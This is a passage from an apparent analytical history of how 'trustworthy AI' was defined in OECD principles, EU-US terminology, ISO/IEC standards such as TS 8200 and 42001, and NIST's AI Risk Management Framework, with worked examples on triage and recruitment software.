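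In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) explained where this idea came from. Governments had discussed the risk of humans losing control over AI at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and more summits were due in Korea and France. The EU group had moved its long-term scenarios to a footnote in 2019, but five years later summit diplomacy brought a related concern into the OECD's principles. In its explanation, the OECD did not derive this concern from the idea of trustworthiness.

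In the new paragraph, "undesired behaviour" covers even a system that has not yet hurt anybody, so an operator need not wait for damage. The word "safely", which was not in the wording proposed in the April report, matters because abruptly switching off software that controls traffic signals could cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent.

But the paragraph does not specify who should provide the mechanism, whereas the two it displaced were addressed to AI actors. It does not require that a human be able to use the mechanism, although the OECD's summary of the revision adds "by human interaction". It also does not require anyone to test the mechanism, so a company could claim to follow the principle with an off switch it has never tried. In June 2026 the OECD's explanatory page still presented traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep systems safe and gave no guidance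 on overriding a system.

The available evidence does not link any technical standard to this wording, and a similar clause in a standard would be weak evidence of a link. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) already required US federal agencies to keep ways of deactivating AI that did not perform as intended. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it. A European committee writing a clause on stopping a system would have taken its instructions from the Act.

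Other changes in 2024 filled some of the gaps in the table. "Human determination" became "human agency and oversight", the heading of the EU group's first requirement. Information about a system should now cover its "capabilities and limitations", which is close to what the auditor of the recruitment software was looking for. AI actors' duty to explain the factors behind an output in plain language became weaker, and now applies only "where feasible and useful". Accuracy, reproducibility and auditability are still missing.

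### How other governments used the term

Angel Gurría, then the OECD's Secretary-General, predicted in 2019 that the principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". Governments did refer to them but seldom defined the term.

- The G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles in June 2019. It took them from the OECD's text and added no definition. According to Lewis and colleagues, it adopted only the principles themselves and merely "noted" the part on national policy and international cooperation.
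- The US executive order of December 2020 has "trustworthy" in its title and no formal definition, but it does have its own principles. govCDOiq's *EO 13960 Promoting the Use of Trustworthy AI in the Federal Government* lists them, among them that AI should be accurate, resilient, understandable and regularly monitored. The order also makes agencies keep an inventory of their uses of AI. It leaves out national security and defence, as Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* noted.
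- The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, promised at its first meeting in Pittsburgh in September 2021 to develop trustworthy AI. For the shared commitment behind this, it cited the OECD Recommendation. It did not cite the EU group's guidelines, even though the EU was one of the two parties.
- UNESCO, in its recommendation on AI ethics of November 2021, called the trustworthiness of AI systems essential to its own list of values and principles, without defining it.

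The G20 and Pittsburgh texts don't define the term, and neither does the document they cite. The lack of a definition is consistent with the view that the EU group gave the term a definite meaning that other governments then weakened, but it may instead come from the cited document.

The account fits the OECD less well because the OECD committee approved its draft in March 2019, a month before the EU group published the definition with three components (lawful, ethical and robust). OECD experts therefore could not have diluted that definition, though they could have borrowed from the group's December draft. The OECD also says its project was about trust from May 2018, before the EU group existed, though it wrote that description afterwards.

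It is uncertain whether US officials took the term from Europe. The phrase became common in US policy papers only after the EU group's draft of December 2018, and an executive order of February 2019 mentions "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The timing fits European influence, but many similar expressions were in use, and engineers had called computer systems trustworthy for years, so US officials may well have arrived at the term independently. The 2020 order is also hardly a weaker version of the European guidelines, since it instructs federal agencies, while the guidelines only advised companies.

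As the term spread, each body attached its own list to it or used another body's. The OECD's list and the US order's differed so much that the term they shared cannot have had much influence on their contents.

The OECD's definition of an "AI system", as revised in November 2023, did enter law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use it. Lawmakers need such a definition to decide which products a law covers, and the OECD had one ready.

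The OECD's evidence for wider influence is weaker. The OECD counted 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions by January 2024 and reported progress under each principle it reviewed. Governments supplied these entries, and an initiative counts if it relates to a principle, even if the principles did not prompt it. The OECD's examples for transparency include a 2016 French law on government algorithms, which predates the Recommendation by three years. Stronger evidence comes from countries such as Korea and Italy, which told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles in their national strategies.

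Lewis and colleagues describe a group in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, that began work on ethical and societal issues in 2019. The group had to avoid adopting any specific set of values, which made the OECD's and the EU group's principles hard for it to use. It considered starting from ISO's existing guidance on social responsibility, because ISO's members had already accepted it.

### The EU-US terminology

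The EU and the US made a more deliberate attempt to agree on meanings. In May 2023 experts working for the two sides published the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to reduce compliance costs and prepare the two sides to jointly lead the development of "an international standard for Trustworthy AI", but they did not aim for complete harmonisation.

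The experts chose terms by asking whether each was essential to a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would help cooperation. They then compared existing European and American definitions and picked one, merged them or wrote their own. The first edition has 65 terms, four of which show how much the results varied.

| Term | Definition on the EU side | Definition on the US side | Joint definition |
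|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on new inputs | Early estimates are close to later ones | The EU side's |
| Robustness | Technical robustness, plus attention to the social setting | Performance holds up in varied circumstances | Both, merged |
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents, including those from a wrongly specified objective | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The US side's, from an ISO/IEC document |
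| Trustworthy AI | Lawful, ethical and robust | NIST's list of characteristics | Both, one after the other |

The EU side had taken its definition of safety from work by Amodei and colleagues on accidents in machine learning. Under that definition, accidents happen when developers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make errors in implementation. The joint definition keeps only the outcome, so it may exclude some accidents that the EU side's definition covers. For example, recruitment software might learn to copy a firm's past prejudices because its developers told it to predict whom the firm used to hire. That is an accident on the EU side's definition, but it is hard to call it a safety failure on the joint one, since it endangers nobody's life, health or property.

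The experts set aside another 41 terms as "pending", mostly because lawmakers were still defining them. These included "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "misuse" and "artificial general intelligence". The experts reasonably avoided interfering with the negotiations on the AI Act, but this left their vocabulary for a risk-based approach without a definition of risk.

A four-week call for comments in late 2023 brought 34 contributions. The experts discarded comments on pending terms. In the second edition of its terminology, published in April 2024, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council added 13 terms and amended 24. Four of the added terms ("AI system", its life cycle, "training data" and "deep fake") had been pending, and the experts could now take their definitions from the OECD or the AI Act. "Risk" and "harm" remained undefined. The experts considered the absence of comments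 on 24 of the original 65 terms evidence of an emerging consensus, but with so few contributions, it could equally mean that nobody had looked at those terms closely.

The second edition added one sentence to the entry for "trustworthy AI", basing the concept on respect for human rights and democratic values. The entry still lists the European components and the American characteristics side by side, with no rule for a system that meets one set but fails the other. Both sides could agree to the entry without changing what they asked of developers.

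## Trustworthiness in ISO and IEC standards, 1999 to 2026

Engineers were calling computer systems trustworthy almost twenty years before the EU's expert group first met. They worried about crashes and hackers, and ISO and IEC based their vocabulary mostly on this tradition.

### Trustworthy computing

In 1999 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report on large networks such as the telephone system and the internet. The committee called a network trustworthy if it does what people require of it despite disruption, human error and hostile attack, and does nothing else. It listed correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability as aspects of trustworthiness.

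The committee chose "trustworthiness" because each established term, such as "security", reflected the priorities of one profession. It wanted engineers to consider the properties together, since improving one can damage another. Blocking all access to a database keeps its data confidential but makes the database useless, and running copies on several machines protects against breakdowns but gives attackers more targets. Because testing can reveal a flaw but cannot show that no others remain, the committee recommended improving assurance "without any pretense" that its level could be quantified.

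Microsoft adopted the word in January 2002, when Bill Gates told all staff in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing" now came before everything else. The Register reprinted the memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wanted computing to be as dependable as electricity and listed availability, security and privacy as key aspects. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) lists the programme's four pillars as security, privacy, reliability and business practices. The company trained its developers, began releasing security fixes on a predictable schedule in 2003, and published its procedure for secure development in 2008.

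But the change had started before the memo. Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, recalls in the same collection that two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, made some customers reconsider the company's web server in 2001. That autumn, one team stopped development to train everybody in security and look for bugs. The attacks had made this work urgent, and the memo later named it and extended it to the whole company.

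NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* linked trustworthiness to security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. Cyber-physical systems connect computing to machinery, as in self-driving cars and electricity grids. NIST defined trustworthiness as the "demonstrable likelihood that the system performs according to designed behavior", as quoted in Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system*.

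None of these lists includes fairness, transparency or human oversight. All three include privacy, so the engineers' idea of trustworthiness covered more than whether machines work, but only Microsoft's "business practices" concerns how an organisation behaves.

### From an inventory to a definition

ISO and IEC run their work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, the parent of the AI subcommittee SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026) describes how a JTC 1 advisory group defined the term. Between December 2018 and September 2019, the group held seven online meetings, averaging about 20 participants, and one two-day meeting in person. It first updated an inventory of work on trustworthiness, then looked for elements common to the contributions. From these it derived its definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable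 way".

The EU group and the OECD were finishing their principles in the same months. They started from values, whereas the JTC 1 advisory group started from what committees on all kinds of information technology were already doing. In November 2019 JTC 1 replaced the advisory group with a permanent working group, WG 13.

SC 42 first published the definition in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). WG 13's own vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary*, followed in 2022. The definition is not specific to AI, and ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2024) uses it for connected devices.

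A note to the definition gives examples of characteristics. The 2020 report lists twelve: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. The 2022 vocabulary adds accuracy, controllability and robustness. Neither list includes fairness, although both are open-ended.

ISO/IEC TS 5723 takes most of its definitions from existing standards, some on subjects far from AI. Its definition of transparent information comes from a standard on the carbon footprint of printed matter, and one of its definitions of resilience from a standard on sustainable buildings. Its definition of robustness is adapted from SC 42's vocabulary, which required a system to maintain its performance under "any" circumstances. No system can do that, and TS 5723 changed "any" to "a variety of".

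WG 13 has taken much longer to explain trustworthiness than the advisory group took to define it. In December 2025, national bodies began voting on a second committee draft of ISO/IEC 31303, *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*. By October 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed it as a draft international standard, the next stage, and still under ballot. WG 13 had cancelled a related project in 2024 to wait for this standard. SC 42 therefore published its main standards on trustworthy AI before the general account of trustworthiness was finished.

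### Whose expectations, and who checks them

ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes that they are. For hospital triage software, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, stakeholders include managers, nurses, patients, their families and the vendor. The definition of trustworthiness gives none of them priority.

It also doesn't name anyone to do the verifying, so a vendor can verify its own product. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that collects SC 42's definitions, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils specified requirements. A note adds that this "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". Validation, a separate term, covers whether the specification suits the intended use.

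Someone therefore has to turn expectations into specified requirements before anyone can verify them. But *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, by Lewis, Filip and Pandit, holds that stakeholders need not state their expectations, and that this is the main difference between trustworthiness and quality. For example, a patient who has never heard of the triage software still expects it not to overlook a heart attack. Unstated expectations like this can still be verified if someone writes them down as requirements. The definition doesn't say who should do this, and in practice the vendor usually does.

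The definition sets no minimum, so a system can satisfy it by meeting low expectations. If a vendor warns on every screen that its software often misses strokes, nurses will learn to expect missed strokes, and the vendor can verify that the software meets their expectations. Patients and regulators are also stakeholders, and they will expect more. The weakness therefore matters most when the people affected don't know about the system or have no one to speak for them.

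Stakeholders can also want incompatible things. Nurses who face constant false alarms may want the software to flag fewer patients, while patients would rather it flagged too many. For a given model, raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, so no setting satisfies everybody. The EU group gave some guidance on trade-offs and held that certain rights could not be balanced against other interests, but the ISO/IEC definition includes no such guidance or limits.

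Lewis and colleagues discuss a harder case, China's social credit system. Critics see it as a threat to individual freedom, while the government emphasises its benefits to society and Chinese media report public support. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether that support came from communitarian values or from reluctance to criticise a policy. Under the ISO/IEC definition, such a system might be trustworthy in one country and untrustworthy in another. If people are afraid to complain, the expectations they state are also poor evidence of what they really expect.

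That flexibility probably helped WG 13, whose members include the standards bodies of the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Sweden. They would have struggled to agree on a list of fundamental rights.

The definition also improves on NIST's by referring to expectations rather than design. Recruitment software built to copy a firm's past hiring performs "according to designed behavior", as NIST's definition requires, but rejected applicants may reasonably have expected something better. However, ISO and IEC dropped the part of the 1999 definition that rules out anything beyond what people require, so an unforeseen behaviour may not breach any written expectation.

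### What SC 42 built

SC 42 held its first meeting in April 2018 and named one of its working groups, WG 3, "Trustworthiness". By November 2025, SC 42 had 39 published standards and 46 projects, according to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a data sheet from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body. Lewis, Filip and Pandit report that WG 3 planned its work by looking for gaps in existing standards and in new policy documents such as the EU group's guidelines and the OECD principles. But SC 42 usually filled the gaps by extending existing ISO and IEC standards. Its risk management standard adapts ISO 31000, and its quality model extends an older series on software quality.

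The table sorts five of SC 42's documents by their main content.

| Document | Main kind of content | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), overview of trustworthiness | Informative survey | None |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), concepts and terminology | Definitions | Only through other standards |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), quality model | Definitions arranged as a model | A checklist for a company's own requirements |
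| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), controllability | Mostly guidance, with a clause of requirements | Limited |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), management system | Process requirements | Basis for certification |

None of the five sets an error rate.

TR 24028 covers bias, unpredictability and attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data or stealing the model. It also covers ways to reduce each problem. Its scope excludes levels of trustworthiness, so it cannot support a claim that one system is more trustworthy than another.

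SC 42's vocabulary, 22989, is also a European standard. CEN approved the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), without changes in June 2023, and national bodies had to withdraw any conflicting standards by that December. Europe now has both the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness and the EU group's.

ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), is more explicit about errors than most documents on trustworthy AI. It states that AI systems do not usually give correct results in every case, that "a certain error rate is expected", and that developers therefore need to measure errors carefully, and it refers them to another document for methods. It also adds several properties to the older ones for software, including two about control. "User controllability" is how well a user can intervene in time, and "intervenability" is how well an operator can intervene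 in time to prevent harm.

This model covers most of the ethical subjects in the EU group's seven requirements in a single note. The note groups fairness, accountability, privacy, human control, labour practices and several other matters under one property, "societal and ethical risk mitigation". A company that uses the model to check whether its requirements are complete could write one sentence about society and count the property as covered.

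WG 3's matrix, which dates from about 2022, has a row for each characteristic and a column for each SC 42 document. The rows for human dignity, traceability and calibration are empty, but the matrix was unfinished, so this may not mean that no document dealt with them. It also has no mark for a definition of predictability, although 22989 defines the term.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, treats control in more detail than any of the policy documents do. It separates three things that a phrase like "human oversight" runs together:

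- A *control point* is a part of the system where someone can apply control, such as a switch.
- A *transfer of control* is the handover of control points from one controller to another, which takes time and can go wrong.
- A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. An uncertain state counts as unsafe.

Suppose a nurse wants to stop the triage software during a busy night. The switch is a control point, but the nurse also needs to know which patients the software has already ranked, and someone must take over the ranking. If the queue freezes while patients are waiting, the software has stopped but is not in a safe state. TS 8200 also covers how to test whether control works and gives examples of how to document the tests.

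The document allows a "controller" to be a human or "another external agent", so a second AI system can qualify. It sets no general time limit for a handover, which should "ideally" stay within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity. As with error rates, a single figure is unlikely to suit every use.

TS 8200 came out in April 2024, a month before the OECD added its paragraph on overriding and decommissioning AI systems. The OECD cited the 2023 AI Safety Summit as background. WG 3's matrix already lists the TS 8200 project, which puts its start before the summit, so the summit did not prompt SC 42's interest in control.

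### The management standard, ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 approved work on a management system standard in August 2020 and published it as ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO and IEC use the same outline for all their management system standards. Clauses 1 to 3 are introductory, and the requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The table shows what a vendor of triage software might produce for each.

| Clause | Subject | What the vendor could show |
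|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | The products covered; the stakeholders it considers relevant and which of their requirements it will address |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy approved by top management; named people with authority over it |
| 6 | Planning | A risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, an impact assessment and objectives |
| 7 | Support | Evidence that developers are competent; controlled documents |
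| 8 | Operation | Proof that it repeated the assessments when it replaced the model |
| 9 | Evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | What it changed after a hospital reported a missed stroke |

Under Clause 4, the vendor largely decides which stakeholders' expectations count, although an auditor could object if it left out patients.

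Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risks, under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for stakeholders, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The controls include recording where data came from, keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. A control on testing requires the company to define how it will verify and validate the system, and by what criteria.

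The annex is normative, but a company does not have to adopt every control. After assessing its risks, it writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each Annex A control. A vendor that buys no data or models, for example, might exclude a control on suppliers. A company may also add its own controls. The auditor then checks whether the reasons are sound and whether the company operates the listed controls. SC 42 took the statement of applicability from ISO/IEC 27001, the management standard for information security.

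The *impact assessment* is more distinctive because it requires the company to consider consequences for individuals, groups and society. ISO and IEC define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company's objectives need not include the welfare of strangers. The triage vendor might find that its software recognises heart attacks less reliably in women because their symptoms more often differ from the textbook pattern. It must document the finding and take it into account when assessing risks, but the standard sets no level of harm at which it must withdraw the product.

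Little in ISO/IEC 42001 seems to depend on the word "trustworthy". The clauses follow the outline shared by ISO management system standards, the statement of applicability comes from information security, and data protection law already had impact assessments. None of the 38 controls has "trustworthy" in its title, though several have "responsible". An informative annex lists fairness, robustness, safety and transparency as objectives a company might choose.

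### Certifying a triage vendor

Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. The general standard bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems to anyone, which keeps them from auditing their own advice, and requires them to work out how much time each audit needs. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to understand AI as well as auditing, since an auditor who doesn't understand AI may accept a test on the training data as proof that a model works.

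The first certification audit has two stages. Auditors review the vendor's documents and readiness, then interview staff and check samples of records to see whether the vendor does what the documents describe. A serious failure, such as having no impact assessment, prevents certification until the vendor corrects it. A minor lapse requires only a credible plan for correction. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that period.

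Suppose two vendors go through this process. Both sell to hospitals that each see 60,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 2%, or 1,200, need immediate care. Vendor A requires its software to detect 95% of these patients, and Vendor B settles for 80%. Each tests its product, meets its own criterion exactly and files the results. Vendor A's software then misses 60 urgent patients a year at each hospital, and Vendor B's misses 240.

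Both vendors can obtain the certificate. An auditor might question why Vendor B chose 80%, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to settle the argument. The auditor would have a much clearer case against a vendor that promised 95%, measured 80% and did nothing. Certification can therefore expose a gap between a company's plans and its conduct, but two companies with very different plans can both pass.

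The auditors check a sample of the vendor's records and don't run the model on patients. The vendor may also replace the model before they return. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certifiers, reflects this limit. Under it, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use the mark to suggest that the product itself conforms.

### Is a management standard worth having?

The main criticism is that a company chooses much of what the auditor will assess it against: the scope, the relevant stakeholders, the controls and the criteria for success. A careless company can make poor choices and still document them well.

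Even so, a management standard can cover the changes vendors make when they retrain a model, while a product test result applies to only one version. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan its changes and to repeat its assessments when a change is significant. That is more specific than the EU group's answer to Loi's question about retrained models.

Microsoft's experience somewhat supports the idea that better processes lead to better products. David Weston, Microsoft's head of operating system security, concluded that good security comes from good engineering throughout a company, not from hiring more security specialists. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who won one of Microsoft's first prizes for security research, thinks exploitable bugs are harder to find than they were twenty years ago, although there are more places to look. These opinions are weak evidence because they appear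 in Microsoft's own anniversary collection, though Forshaw's may deserve more weight because he makes a living from finding the company's mistakes.

Microsoft's development procedure included a "bug bar", a level of severity above which developers had to fix a bug before release. Microsoft set the bar for its product teams, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the audited company sets its own. A hospital could likewise set a requirement for its vendor by writing a minimum detection rate into their contract. It would still need the vendor's test results to check that rate, and a certified vendor should have them on file.

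## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its rewording, 2019 to 2026

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, the US government's main text on trustworthy AI, in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, and following it earns no official certificate. NIST wrote it on instructions from Congress and took several definitions from ISO and IEC. In 2025 the White House told NIST to remove certain subjects from the framework, and in 2026 it told federal agencies to replace the term "AI".

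### From a standards plan to version 1.0

A presidential order of February 2019 directed NIST to plan the federal government's role in AI standards, and NIST delivered the plan that August. Congress then told NIST, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI within two years. The Act also required NIST to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and named a dozen of them, including explainability, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and bias.

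The Act is good evidence that the word "trustworthiness" helped determine what NIST's framework would cover, because NIST had to write about it regardless of what its staff preferred. But Congress also supplied the list of twelve items, so a law on "responsible AI" with the same list would probably have led to much the same chapters.

According to the overview on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months. They answered a request for information, attended workshops and commented on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST published the result as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), in which it promised a formal review by 2028.

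### Seven characteristics and their sources

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table shortens its definitions.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Source NIST gives |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system suits its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | ISO 9000 for validation; ISO/IEC TS 5723 for reliability |
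| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades safely | ISO/IEC TS 5723, adapted, for resilience |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs | None |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context | None |
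| Privacy-enhanced | Norms and practices safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity | None from ISO or IEC |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system's makers address harmful bias and discrimination | None |

The definitions NIST borrowed from ISO and IEC mostly concern whether an AI system works. NIST had no such wording for the characteristics that concern how people are treated, and it defined these more loosely. For fairness, it lists concerns such as equality and equity, and notes that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures.

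NIST is more useful on bias. It describes three kinds, all of which can occur without any intent to discriminate. In recruitment software, *systemic* bias might come from a firm's past habit of promoting men, *statistical* bias from a training sample with too few women, and *human-cognitive* bias from recruiters who treat a high score as proof of ability. NIST adds that managing harmful bias does not make a system fair. For example, software could be equally accurate for every group and still be unusable for a blind applicant.

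NIST once defined the trustworthiness of computer-controlled machinery as the likelihood that a system performs as designed. In the AI framework, it instead calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum". This description can include a rejected applicant's complaint about a system's design, but it doesn't give engineers a quantity to calculate.

In a diagram, NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base of the other characteristics because it considers validity and reliability necessary for trustworthiness. A hospital triage program that misses strokes, for example, is not trustworthy even if it keeps patients' data private and explains each mistake. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them.

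The diagram doesn't fit well with NIST's statement that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If so, every characteristic that applies to a system is necessary, and the base differs less from the other characteristics than the diagram suggests.

### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions:

- **Govern.** The organisation sets policies, trains staff and makes named people responsible. This function runs through the other three.
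- **Map.** It works out what the system is for, who will use it, where, and whom it might harm. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy the system at all.
- **Measure.** It chooses metrics, tests the system and keeps monitoring it in use.
- **Manage.** It decides which risks to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept, and prepares for incidents.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. In a typical subcategory, Measure 2.10, the system's privacy risk "is examined and documented". Under ISO's rules on verbs, this is neither a requirement nor a recommendation, because it contains no "shall" or "should". The only "shall" in the tables is in an example of a system requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". CEN-CENELEC would probably reject that clause as impossible to verify.

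NIST also lets organisations pick the subcategories that suit their resources. An auditor would therefore struggle to record a nonconformity against the framework itself, though a company could adopt parts of it as policy and have an auditor check whether it follows that policy.

Little of the framework's structure seems to come from the word "trustworthy". NIST notes that its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks also consist of functions and outcomes, and it took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000. The vocabulary matters most in Measure 2, the category in which the organisation evaluates the system for the trustworthy characteristics.

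Under that category, an organisation has to *demonstrate* that a system is valid, reliable and safe, but it only has to evaluate or examine security, transparency, privacy and fairness and document what it finds. To this extent, the base in NIST's diagram does affect the text. A company that discovers its software rejects women twice as often as men, and files the result, has done what Measure 2.11 describes, though it would still have to decide under Manage what to do about it.

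### One characteristic, from policy to off switch

Suppose a vendor developed triage software using records from city hospitals and now wants to sell it to rural hospitals. In tests, the software detects 92% of urgent patients in cities but only 84% in rural areas. The table traces "valid and reliable" through the subcategories relevant to the sale.

| Subcategory | What the vendor does | What NIST leaves to the vendor |
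|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.2 | Writes validity and reliability into its release policy | What the policy demands |
| Map 1.1 | Records who will use the software in rural hospitals, and how | Which differences from city hospitals matter |
| Map 1.5 | Determines and documents its risk tolerance | The tolerance |
| Measure 2.1 and 2.3 | Documents its test sets and tests under conditions like those in rural hospitals | The size and source of the test set |
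| Measure 2.5 | Demonstrates validity and reliability, and documents how far the results generalise | The detection rate that counts as valid |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitors the software in use | How often, and by what measure |
| Manage 1.1 | Decides whether to go ahead | The decision |
| Manage 1.4 | Documents the remaining risk to buyers and users | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Manage 2.4 | Makes somebody responsible for deactivating software that departs from its intended performance | How large a departure triggers this |

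A vendor that works through these steps honestly will have the 84% figure on file, and a hospital can ask for it. This is useful because a vendor that tested only on city records would not know the figure. But NIST sets no minimum that would make 84% too low. It states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and it leaves metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgement.

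NIST also publishes an online playbook that suggests actions for each subcategory. For Measure 2.5, the suggestions include defining the conditions under which the organisation will validate the system, and documenting how it measures validity, robustness and reliability. The playbook is also voluntary, and a vendor that followed these suggestions would learn more about its product but could still choose its own pass mark.

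NIST's stated reasons for this restraint are that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use and that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure trustworthiness. It warns that organisations can game a metric or oversimplify what it measures. NIST does offer some guidance on method. For example, it says accuracy figures should always come with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. A vendor that quoted only the 92% figure to a rural hospital would be ignoring this advice.

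### What NIST says about trade-offs

NIST expects the characteristics of trustworthy AI to conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and making a model easier to interpret may reveal private data. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness.

To see how the last conflict arises, suppose a hospital adds random noise to its counts of missed cases before publishing them, so that nobody can identify a patient. The noise changes each count by up to four. If the software missed 800 of 4,000 urgent patients in a large group, the published miss rate will be within a tenth of a percentage point of the true 20%. If it missed 8 of 40 in a small minority group, the published rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The noise protects the smaller group's privacy, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the software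 serves that group as well as the larger one.

NIST holds that analysis can show whether a trade-off between trustworthiness characteristics exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and NIST says organisations should decide in a transparent and justifiable way. The EU's expert group went further, holding that some rights are not open to balancing, whereas NIST gives no characteristic this protection.

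The framework comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risk. If a system is already doing severe harm or threatens a catastrophe, NIST advises the organisation to halt work on it and withdraw it safely until the risks are under control. This advice is stronger than anything in the 72 subcategories. But the organisation itself judges whether its risks have reached that level, and NIST gives it no figure or test to use.

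### Do researchers and governments mean the same things?

NIST knew that people used its terms in different ways. Two months after releasing the framework, it published *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), a glossary meant to give organisations a common language.

In *Trust Issues* (2024), Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco of Georgetown University examined how far scientists already shared NIST's vocabulary. They used a classifier to pick out 2.3 million AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 from 184 million documents in six databases. They searched the titles and abstracts for 13 terms, most of them from NIST's framework, and found at least one in 322,209 papers, or about 14%. They then reviewed the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term, 650 in all.

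| Term | How the 50 most cited papers used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Over half in NIST's sense; about a third were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half in NIST's sense; the rest were about using AI to make another activity safer |
| Security | Mostly AI applied to security research; a few in NIST's sense |
| Privacy | The vast majority in NIST's sense |
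| Bias | Nearly two-thirds in a technical sense; a third about racial or gender bias or ways of addressing bias |

In its technical sense, "bias" refers to the assumptions a learning algorithm needs in order to generalise from examples, and to some of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, neither of which has anything to do with discrimination. An official who counted papers on "bias" to measure research on discrimination would badly overestimate it. The exact proportion of papers using each sense is uncertain, because the project's earlier report on the same collection described the two uses as evenly split.

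Toney-Wails and colleagues also found that researchers and governments emphasise different subjects. In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in 276, the fewest of any term, although accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents.

This research cannot show that NIST influenced scientists, because the papers it covers stop in 2021 and the framework came out in 2023. It suggests that NIST chose words already in use. The search also could not find neglected subjects outside the list. The team left out "valid" and "accurate" as too general, so the study provides little evidence about validity, which is half of "valid and reliable", the characteristic NIST treats as the base.

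The team annotated ten government documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency appeared consistently, but the details varied. Four of the countries gave the people affected a role in judging fairness, while Canada relied on its existing law of fair procedure, including the right to be heard. Under British guidance, people should be able to discuss a decision with a competent human. The US executive order of 2020 called for explanations to "others, as appropriate".

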